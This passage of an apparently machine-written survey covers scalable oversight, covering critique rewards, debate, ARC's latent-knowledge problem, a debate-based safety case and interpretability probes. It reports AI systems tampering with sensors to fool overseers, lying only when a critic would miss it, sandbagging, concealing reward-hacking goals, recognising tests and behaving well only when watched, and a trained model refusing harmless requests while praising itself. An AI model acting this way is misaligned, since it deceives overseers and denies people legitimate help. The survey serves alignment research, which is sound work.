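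A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model received this score as a bonus only if it also chose the right response.

Across seven benchmarks, a reward model based on Gemma 3 averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% when rewarded only for its choice and 67.2% for the earlier method, which rewards similarity to human critiques. Without the bonus, 26% of correct choices came with unreliable critiques, up from 17%. The benefit grew with the number of human critiques, which is some evidence that people contributed information missing from the recorded choices.

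It is less clear whether a policy trained against such a judge would learn to exploit it. Li and colleagues' policies did somewhat better than policies trained with the other methods, but they were trained against the reward model for only 100 steps. In the experiment at Meta and Yale, gold scores began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. An AI model also judged the quality of the critiques. A human critique now reaches the policy through four models: one that extracts the key points, one that writes new lists, one that checks critiques, and the reward model itself.

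### When a program gives the reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the evaluator with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. This works well for mathematics and programming because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model is unlikely to reach a correct solution by chance.

However, "verifiable" can mean only that an output matches a record. Liu, Yu and colleagues used such a reward to train their reasoning judges:

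reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the score the judge predicts and s is the gold judge's score. If the gold judge gives a worthless refusal 9 points and the smaller judge predicts 6, the smaller judge receives 0.89, and it would receive the full 1 for making the gold judge's mistake exactly. The check itself is perfectly reliable, but the record it relies on is another model's opinion. If the record were a person's choice, the same procedure would be close to fitting an ordinary reward model. Whether RLVR departs from human feedback therefore depends on what the program checks against. With a proof checker, the departure is clear.

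### Is it still human feedback?

RLAIF with written principles can be seen as RLHF with the human contribution moved to an earlier step, because people still have authority over the judgments. In Constitutional AI, people chose the principles, decided which model would apply them and changed the wording when they disliked the results. On this view, they are responsible for the model's judgments, just as an employer who writes a policy is still responsible for it when a manager enforces it. A model already made most of the individual decisions in the 2017 experiments, where the reward model did so.

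One weakness in this argument is that sixteen sentences of principles can't fully define harm, so the feedback model fills in the rest from what it learned in pretraining. People wrote most of the pretraining text too, but not as judgments about how an AI system should behave. If learning from human writing were enough to make a reward human-derived, the term would apply to nearly every reward from a language model and wouldn't help tell them apart.

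The more serious objection is that people may be unable to correct a reward even when it can be traced back to them. The researchers at Meta and Yale wrote the judge's instructions, which asked for helpfulness and accuracy and included rules against manipulation, so the reward was human-derived by the definition used here. It still trained a model to refuse harmless requests and praise itself for doing so. When the policy and the judge share an error, the judge gives it a high score, and nothing in the training loop reveals it. Adding debate to RLAIF gives a critic an incentive to expose such errors, but an AI judge still decides who wins.

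Two questions are therefore useful for any training method: whether its reward comes from people's judgments, and whether people review the policy's outputs and can change the reward in response. Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards met both conditions in their developers' tests. RLAIF without such checks still takes its reward from people's judgments but lacks the human review. RLVR with a sound checker doesn't take its reward from people's judgments, and it needs little human review for the narrow property that the program tests.

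People can check without judging every output. The refusal trick appeared so consistently that a person reading a handful of responses would have found it. Rarer faults are harder to catch. Someone who reads 100 random responses has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of all responses. If the fault is too subtle for the auditor to recognize, reading more responses won't help. The auditor then needs the kind of assistance that debate and recursive reward modeling were meant to give the evaluator.

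## Two problems that judging outputs may not solve

Even with excellent AI assistance, an auditor can judge only the model's outputs, and critics point to two problems that this may not solve. First, the model may have information that no evaluator could discover by studying those outputs. Second, even if every reward in training is correct, the model may behave differently once people start using it.

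### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem of hidden information with an AI system that guards a diamond. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organization. The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and the system decides what to do in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
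2. A person watches predicted videos and rates how good the outcomes look. A second model learns to predict these ratings.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person has to judge by the video. Suppose one sequence stops a thief, and another lets the thief leave with the diamond but feeds the camera a picture of it. The two videos look the same, so they get the same rating. A commenter on ARC's announcement of the report explained that the search might come to select the fake because real goals get harder to reach as people set more ambitious tasks, while faking the evidence stays about equally hard.

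More cameras would help, but Christiano and his co-authors didn't want to rely on them because a capable enough system might fool all the cameras at once. They thought it dangerous to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool its overseers.

They wanted to use the predictor's own information instead. To predict that the screen will still show a diamond after the thief has left with it, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. This is latent knowledge, which the model represents internally whether or not it appears in an output. An evaluator who could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still there?" would not need to understand how the tampering worked.

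### A translator and an imitator

The developers could get that answer by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. They would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that belief.

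| What happens | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | Safe | Gone | Safe |

Only the first three rows can appear in the training data, because people would mislabel the fourth. The two reporters give identical answers on those three rows, so their training loss is the same and training does not favor the translator.

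Human labeling errors favor the simulator over the translator. If people label 1,000 situations and make 10 mistakes, a perfect translator matches 990 of the labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. Careful labeling can at best make the two score equally. If training produces the simulator, the search program can again earn high ratings by fooling the person.

### Why a stronger evaluator may not be enough

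Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a situation in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. They wanted a method that would work however far developers scaled up their models, so a single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, was enough to reject a proposal.

The builder might start by having a person plan the tampering and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The planner exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer now makes mistakes in training. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 flaws does not, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

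Christiano and colleagues introduce debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling at this point as ways to improve what people understand. AI assistants trained by these methods would help people learn about the world, and the better-informed people would then plan and label the tampering. The report assumes the best case, in which the assistants are as helpful as they can be and honestly describe what they find. Christiano had already studied other obstacles to debate and amplification, and he considered those that remain in this best case the most severe.

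Their counterexample is that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. They give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does could plausibly cost far more to train.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault's AI without safeguards. Within that limit, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter can then imitate the best-informed person possible within the limit. It passes every test that people and their assistants can set, but still reports that the diamond is safe when the tampering depends on something they never learned.

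The builder's next idea, imitative generalization, skips the teaching and searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. However, the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people could not use it to answer the question they care about.

The counterexample describes a world in which much of a model's knowledge would take too much work to explain. Nobody has measured how closely our world resembles it, so the counterexample does not show that debate would fail in practice. The gap that OpenAI found between the flaws its critic detected and the flaws it described is only weak evidence of a resemblance. People can understand summaries, and better critics might close the gap, whereas ARC is concerned with knowledge that would take people too much work to acquire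 even with good critics.

Looking harder doesn't always solve the problem either. A commenter on ARC's page notes that one can easily construct cases where the diamond has clearly stayed or gone, yet no series of human actions would reveal which. ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, but a later reviewer on the same page wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the problem was still open.

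### Correct rewards and later behavior

Suppose someone solved ARC's problem, so that every reward in training was correct. The total reward would then be

Σ r(x, π(x)), summed over the situations x in training

where π(x) is the model's output in situation x and r is its reward. Nothing in this sum depends on what the model does anywhere else. A model that behaves well because it has the intended goal earns the same total as one that behaves well only when someone is likely to be watching, provided that someone always watches during training. A more perceptive judge doesn't help, because both models give the judge the same outputs.

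Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that advanced language models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, and that this can change how they behave. Good behavior during a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere, though these reports don't establish that the models have harmful goals.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like the brain, argued in 2025 that almost every reward in the research literature has this weakness. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions and their effects on the world. RLHF rewards and the verdicts of a debate judge who reads only the transcript are both behaviorist. Because such a reward can penalize only the lies that are caught, a penalty for lying can't be separated from a penalty for getting caught.

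To illustrate his argument with numbers, suppose a critic exposes 98% of a model's false claims. The model loses 10 points for each false claim the critic exposes, gains 1 point for each one it misses, and gets nothing for an honest answer. A model that lies at random loses an average of 9.78 points per false claim, so it quickly learns not to. But a model that lies only when the critic will miss it gains a point each time. A better critic leaves fewer of these opportunities and makes them harder to recognize, but as long as the model can recognize some, complete honesty does not earn the highest score.

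Penalizing a model when it is caught misbehaving may not remove its motive to misbehave. Byrnes compares such a model to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. The prisoner has learned which attempts fail, but will still leave if a riot opens the front gate.

His argument is mainly about future systems. He thought it would apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning, but he did not believe this was true of models at the time. He thought RLHF was too weak a form of learning to produce elaborate plans, and that it usually rewarded models over short stretches, which limited any incentive to scheme over longer ones.

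Byrnes also considered the idea that overseers could improve along with the model they train. He accepted that AI assistants might keep a comparably capable model from drifting far, but expected them to miss something. A commenter objected that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the model can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes replied that his claim was about what the model would want to do if it were sure it wouldn't get caught, not whether it would ever get the chance. They were largely answering different questions, because assistants that a model can't exploit might keep it under control even if they don't give it the intended goals.

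### If abilities outrun training

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the trouble would come suddenly. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start carrying over to almost every field, but that the good behavior it learned in training will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He cites human evolution as a precedent, because natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet people invented birth control once they were clever enough.

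Soares applies this to training AI systems to be truthful, which is also the goal of debate. He points out that nobody knows how to build a highly capable system that would reliably keep pursuing even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Truthfulness is a harder target, because it depends on what the operators believe and on which ways of explaining an unfamiliar idea in human terms would mislead them.

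He doesn't think a correct reward would be enough either. Much of what people can do comes from books and culture rather than their genes, and he expects AI systems to make similar gains outside training, where nothing corrects their goals. If all of a system's abilities came from training, each training step could improve its behavior slightly along with its abilities. A reporter of the kind ARC wanted could also fail when a system makes these gains, because the system might start using concepts that the reporter has never had to translate.

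Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about friendliness in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those it trained on, but they think whatever produces this appearance will probably not keep the AI friendly after it has matured, invented new technology and given itself new options.

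Soares presented his essay as a summary of his views, not a full defense of them, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the plans he criticized. Most of his case against training methods depends on the sudden jump in abilities. If abilities instead grow gradually and mostly through training, overseers may be able to keep pace, as Google DeepMind's researchers hoped when they used the same model as both solver and critic. That would weaken Soares's argument, but a model could still behave well only when it is observed.

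### Would an honest model be enough?

According to Julian Michael, who worked on several of the debate experiments, supporters of debate can defend the claim that good oversight leads to any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. In his October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he rejected the broader argument, made by some supporters, that truthfulness would solve the rest of alignment because one could ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is. The narrower claim doesn't imply that there is a reliable training signal for what a particular user wants.

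In a common form of RLHF, one person gives an instruction and someone else judges whether the model followed it. The judge sees the instruction but not the intention behind it. Suppose a manager asks for a program that deletes accounts nobody has used for a year, but forgets to exclude accounts that still hold money. A debate could correctly establish that the program follows the instruction, and the model would earn full reward for something the manager didn't want. Michael uses the term "specification gap" for this difference between what people ask for and what they want.

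Developers could have the people who give the instructions judge the results. But people value different things, so debaters would need information about a particular person's values to identify which arguments matter. A model that stands in for the judges would also have to represent many kinds of people, including some not covered by its training data. People can agree much more easily on a general standard for factual accuracy.

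Michael considers another gap, which he calls the idealization gap, more serious. People are often wrong about what they want, and someone may have manipulated them into wanting it. The ideal feedback would come from a wiser version of the same person, who doesn't exist. He says nobody knows how to bridge this gap. He suggests an experiment in which an AI system helps people think through and restate what they want, and they then judge whether the new version is better than the old. He acknowledges that people could be talked into saying yes, so the experiment would also need a way to tell manipulation from real reflection.

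Michael still supported work on debate. His argument leaves debate a large role in questions of fact, and the argument applies equally to every method that learns from people's judgments.

### When the difficulties would arise

Paul Christiano took both problems seriously but continued to defend the approach. He wrote in 2023 that it is hard to estimate during training how likely a model is to turn harmful later. But he thought almost all the arguments for failure apply only to systems beyond human level, and that nobody had shown how far beyond. On his view, the difficulties might become fatal only after AI had already transformed society, including alignment research.

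He also regarded it as an open empirical question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but could not justify putting the chance at 90% rather than 50%. Even a 50% chance would be alarming, so his reply is a better argument against the claim that the approach is doomed than for the claim that it is safe.

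A member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, discussing the team's plans, similarly thought there had never been a good reason to believe that amplification, debate or RRM would keep working indefinitely. The team member expected scalable oversight to do much of the work of alignment, but not all of it, and only for AI systems that do research at a roughly human level.

The reply depends on developers knowing when to stop relying on the method. In another online discussion, a critic of debate argued that there was no principled argument for how far developers can push debate before it becomes dangerous, and that research on its details was unlikely to produce one.

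### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what a safety case based on debate would have to contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal.

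The sketch's example is a somewhat superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper that would have taken a person one to two weeks. The operators then reset the data center. The main danger the sketch examines is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

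The argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game close to optimally | Training has leveled off, and the agent isn't passing up large rewards | No reliable way to show that it isn't passing them up |
| Agents that play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases | A proof about the debate rules, and tests of human judges | People may make the same mistake again and again |
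| That share stays small while the agent is in use | Debate and retraining continue throughout | Retraining comes too late if one error is disastrous |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, resets and extra checks on each paper | Subtle sabotage could build up over many runs |

To support the claim about optimal play, the team wants exploration guarantees. A debater might never use some of its best arguments, so training would never reinforce them, and its steady performance would be weak evidence of what it could do. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward this way. One suggestion is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing near its best. This approach doesn't require anyone to define or detect scheming, but it only helps if the reward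 is mostly right, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust guarantees a major gap.

People can't answer the questions the agent works on, so the team can't support the claim about wrong answers by checking them against known answers. The team instead imagines a process in which human judges examine every possible argument and counterargument, which would take far too many resources to run. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process is usually right. Random mistakes by the judges should even out during training, but biases they share won't.

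A milder form of ARC's problem arises here. Buhl and colleagues note that turning knowledge gained from long experience into step-by-step arguments could take an enormous number of steps. Good judgment about which research ideas are promising may be this kind of knowledge.

Online training, meaning training that continues while the agent is in use, is the sketch's answer to models that behave well only in training. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the agent retrains on the verdicts at regular intervals, so it never reaches a stage at which rewards stop. The loss compared with a perfectly aligned system then grows roughly as

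ρk√T + ρε′T

T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most a single bad decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ is the share of answers still wrong after debate training. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $100, the agent retrains after every 50 decisions, and 1% of answers stay wrong. Leaving out constant factors, the first term averages $50 per decision over 10,000 decisions and $5 over a million. The second stays at $1 per decision however long the agent runs, because the reward misses those errors.

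This is tolerable if each mistake costs $100, but not if one mistake could release a dangerous system, so the sketch needs a setting where serious harm takes many bad actions. The team assumes that every error the debate misses does as much damage as possible, then asks whether there are enough of them to sabotage a paper. At an error rate of 0.5%, a run of 2,000 actions has 10 bad ones on average, but the errors may not be spread evenly. Over 200 such runs, the same rate allows 10 bad actions in every run or 2,000 in a single run. To guard against a bad paper, a separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time.

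Adding these measures to debate limits the damage from a model's hidden knowledge but doesn't reveal that knowledge. The sketch also leaves out research questions that involve value judgments, so it works around Michael's two gaps but doesn't close them.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong safety case along these lines with current techniques. They expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to work in settings where a few errors could be catastrophic. In those settings, the claims about continued training and tolerable errors both fail. They hope that earlier systems, under conditions as strict as these, could do much of the research needed to align later ones. Even for those earlier systems, they strongly expect exploration guarantees to require new methods for looking inside the model.

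## Reading a model's internals instead of judging its outputs

In RLHF and debate, judges evaluate what models write. Researchers can also examine a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and their activations may reveal the difference.

Much of this work relies on probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. A probe for truth is a simple version of the reporter that ARC wanted, so it raises the same question of whether its predictions reflect the model's knowledge or people's beliefs.

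### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. People may label hard questions wrongly, but a statement and its negation can't both be true, whatever anyone believes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a pattern in the activations that has this property:

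1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes the obvious difference in their last word.
4. Fit a probe that gives each text a probability of being true: p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

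Fitting the probe means minimizing this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, in square brackets, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy this term. The confidence term prevents this, because it is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. The table shows some possible results for the question about cats. The answer is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

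| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

The last row has the same loss as the first but gives the wrong answer. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't identify which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set, which requires an answer key. They also described a way to choose the assignment without an answer key, using statements joined by "and".

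They tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as classifying movie reviews and answering common-sense questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time across five of the models, leaving out one that had already trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for bias toward one answer. A probe fitted to correct labels reached 83.7%, about 12 points higher than CCS, which uses no labels.

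In the more relevant test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. For this model, at least, the activations still contained the right answer when the output was wrong.

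### What else the search can find

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, even one unrelated to knowledge. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an odd number of words, and do the reverse for questions with an even number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

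The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that fitting would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked it whether movie reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. Whether a probe did this depended only on the random values from which its fitting started.

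A more realistic version added an opinion, also chosen at random, from a character called Alice. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics.

These probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the movie review test, a probe could instead have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Either way, the probe had not found the right answer.

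They expect better methods to face the same difficulty. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups or cultures believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more rules of logic would not necessarily separate the two. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

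Probes fitted to correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but no one can reliably supply such labels for questions beyond human ability.

### Probes on "quirky" models

A possible solution is to fit a probe to questions people can answer and hope that it also works on harder ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this with models they had trained to make systematic mistakes. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a false rule when it contained the name Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high, so a model would accept 213 + 452 = 765 and reject 665.

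The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets. They fitted probes to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's output was unreliable. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Probes fitted to Bob's false answers scored 0.53 on average, and probes fitted to Alice's correct answers to hard questions scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap each method recovered. None of the methods used labels for Bob's questions or for hard ones, except that the method in the last row used them to decide which direction meant "true".

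| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Probe fitted to labeled contrast pairs, Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, all questions | 15% |

The best probe scored 0.79. It recovered 89% of the gap in an easier test that switched from Alice's questions to Bob's but kept the difficulty the same.

The last row weakens the case for CCS, since its main advantage was supposed to be that it could use questions nobody can label. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers varied the prompt style for one model, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the labeled probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

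These results are more encouraging for labeled probes. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's output were the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either one. When the two differed on Bob's questions, probes in the middle layers of the network mostly predicted the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes predicted the output.

But the experiment doesn't test the hardest part of ARC's problem. The models had learned the right answers for Alice, and the questions were about things people understand, such as arithmetic and geography. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a probe would also recover a fact that depends on concepts people lack.

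Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unusual activity without deciding what was true. They recorded how probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new scores were from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The method may partly have been detecting the name Bob, but it did worse on datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's rule, so the name probably isn't the whole explanation.

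### Auditing a model for hidden behavior

A probe tests for something the researcher has already chosen, but an auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden objective without knowing what it is.

Researchers practice auditing models by planting a behavior in one and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing tools on such models, recounts a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The result doesn't show how much of their success came from internal tools and how much from questioning the model. In another experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could study only outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

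Internal access isn't always necessary to uncover what a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the model's training data or its prompt. Methods that used only the model's outputs recovered the word, and so did methods that examined its activations.

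*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when outputs are enough to find a bias. An AI auditor searched for biases planted in a set of models. With access only to outputs, it was much more successful when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). Tools for reading a model's internals would be most valuable for biases that the model acts on without mentioning.

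### Words a model does not say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding such unspoken content. The lens turns a model's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later.

The lens starts from an activation in one of the model's middle layers. The researchers calculate how a small change in that activation would alter the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts, because the effect in a single prompt might depend on its particular context. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

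lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation and W is the model's table for converting final-layer activations into word scores. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words describe what the activation represents.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

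The safety results are more important. In alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens even when the output didn't express them. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code.

Sometimes the lens also showed "fake" or "fictional" during a test, which suggests the model had recognized that the situation wasn't real. When the researchers removed these representations from the activations, the model could show harmful tendencies it had not shown before. This result is the strongest recent evidence for looking inside models, because the unmodified model would have passed the same test. It is also directly relevant to models that behave well only when someone is watching.

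Removing part of a model's activations may put it in a state that never occurs in normal use, so its behavior in that state is only indirect evidence of how it would behave outside a test. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It misses most of what the model represents. The absence of "trick" from the readings is therefore weak evidence that a model is honest, although it is a reason to investigate if the word does appear.

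### Do these methods avoid judging behavior?

These methods don't need a person to judge each output once they are in use, but researchers depend more on the model's behavior when building and checking them.

| Method | What it examines | What determines its readings | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Activations | Consistency between "Yes" and "No" | Answer keys |
| Labeled probe | Activations | Examples labeled true or false | Answer keys |
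| Jacobian lens | Activations | Their average effect on the model's words | Changes in behavior when researchers altered the activations |

CCS is the clearest attempt to do without human judgments, but it works less well than probes fitted to labels. People or other models have to supply those labels. However, labeling a statement about cats as true is different from judging that a model behaved well, and the labeled statement doesn't have to be something the model wrote.

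The Jacobian lens uses no such labels, but it defines an internal representation by its effect on what the model would output. Researchers also have to test whether that representation matters by changing it and observing how the model behaves. Anthropic reports that when its researchers prevented Claude from using the part of its activations that the lens describes, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

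A method for reading a model's internals can reveal things that behavior doesn't, even if the method was validated against behavior. Doctors validate a blood test by comparing its results with patients' illnesses, but the test can then detect an illness before symptoms appear. Researchers don't yet know whether a method checked on cases that people understand remains accurate on cases they don't.

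Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than other sources of information, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 10% of a model's false claims and a probe misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of the false claims will get past both, which is another reason to combine the two approaches. But if the probe has learned to imitate the judge, it may miss everything the judge misses.

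### Debaters that inspect each other

In 2020, Hubinger proposed a version of debate in which the models can use interpretability tools on each other. A debater wins by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is deceptive or planning something catastrophic. It can also question and inspect earlier versions of its opponent, so a model can't escape scrutiny by changing what it says.

The judge's verdict is still the reward, as in ordinary debate, but the debaters can argue both about whether an answer is right and about why the model gave it. In principle, this could expose a model that behaves well only during training.

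Hubinger wasn't sure what rule could forbid dangerous deception while still allowing the game to work. In his version, the second debater has to defend an answer it thinks is less likely to be right, so the rule can't ban all deception. He also worried that the debaters would need practice at catching deception, which seems to require training the deceptive models that developers want to avoid. Researchers now deliberately plant hidden behaviors in small models, but it isn't clear that planted deception resembles the kind that might arise by itself.

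In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that interpretability tools could highlight the claims an AI assistant is least confident about, so that a human rater knows where to look. Debaters could also use such tools to argue that an opponent is lying. The tools would have to use little compute, because training involves so many outputs, and work across a wide range of topics. They would not have to be completely reliable, provided that the model couldn't learn to exploit their mistakes.

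Used this way, interpretability is another form of help for the evaluator, as Leike and colleagues had already allowed in their proposal for RRM.

### Internal signals as rewards

Some researchers have gone further and made a probe's score part of the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, to make fewer false claims. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, built the system in several steps:

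1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picks out the factual claims and checks them with a web search.
2. Probes learn to find claims in Gemma's activations and predict which ones Gemini would reject.
3. When a probe flags a claim, the policy has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two more probes, also fitted to Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections.
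5. The policy trains on this score, multiplied by scores for how clear and relevant the response is. The original Gemma gives those other scores by reading the text.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained policy itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from placing its corrections in the text as it wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The final system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to pick the best.

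Training accounted for only part of the improvement. The original model achieved a reduction close to 31% when the same probes flagged its claims and its own corrections were added to the text. Gemini judged the final results with much the same procedure that had produced the probes' labels, so any systematic mistakes it made could have affected both, though the researchers checked many examples by hand.

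Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini to supply the reward for the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000, while their probes cost about $3,800. The probes were also more accurate than Gemma's own written judgments. When the researchers generated 256 corrections for each claim, selecting with the probes gave a success rate almost 15 points higher than selecting by Gemma's written scores. Gemma's activations therefore contained useful information that was missing from its written judgments, as OpenAI had found with its summary critics.

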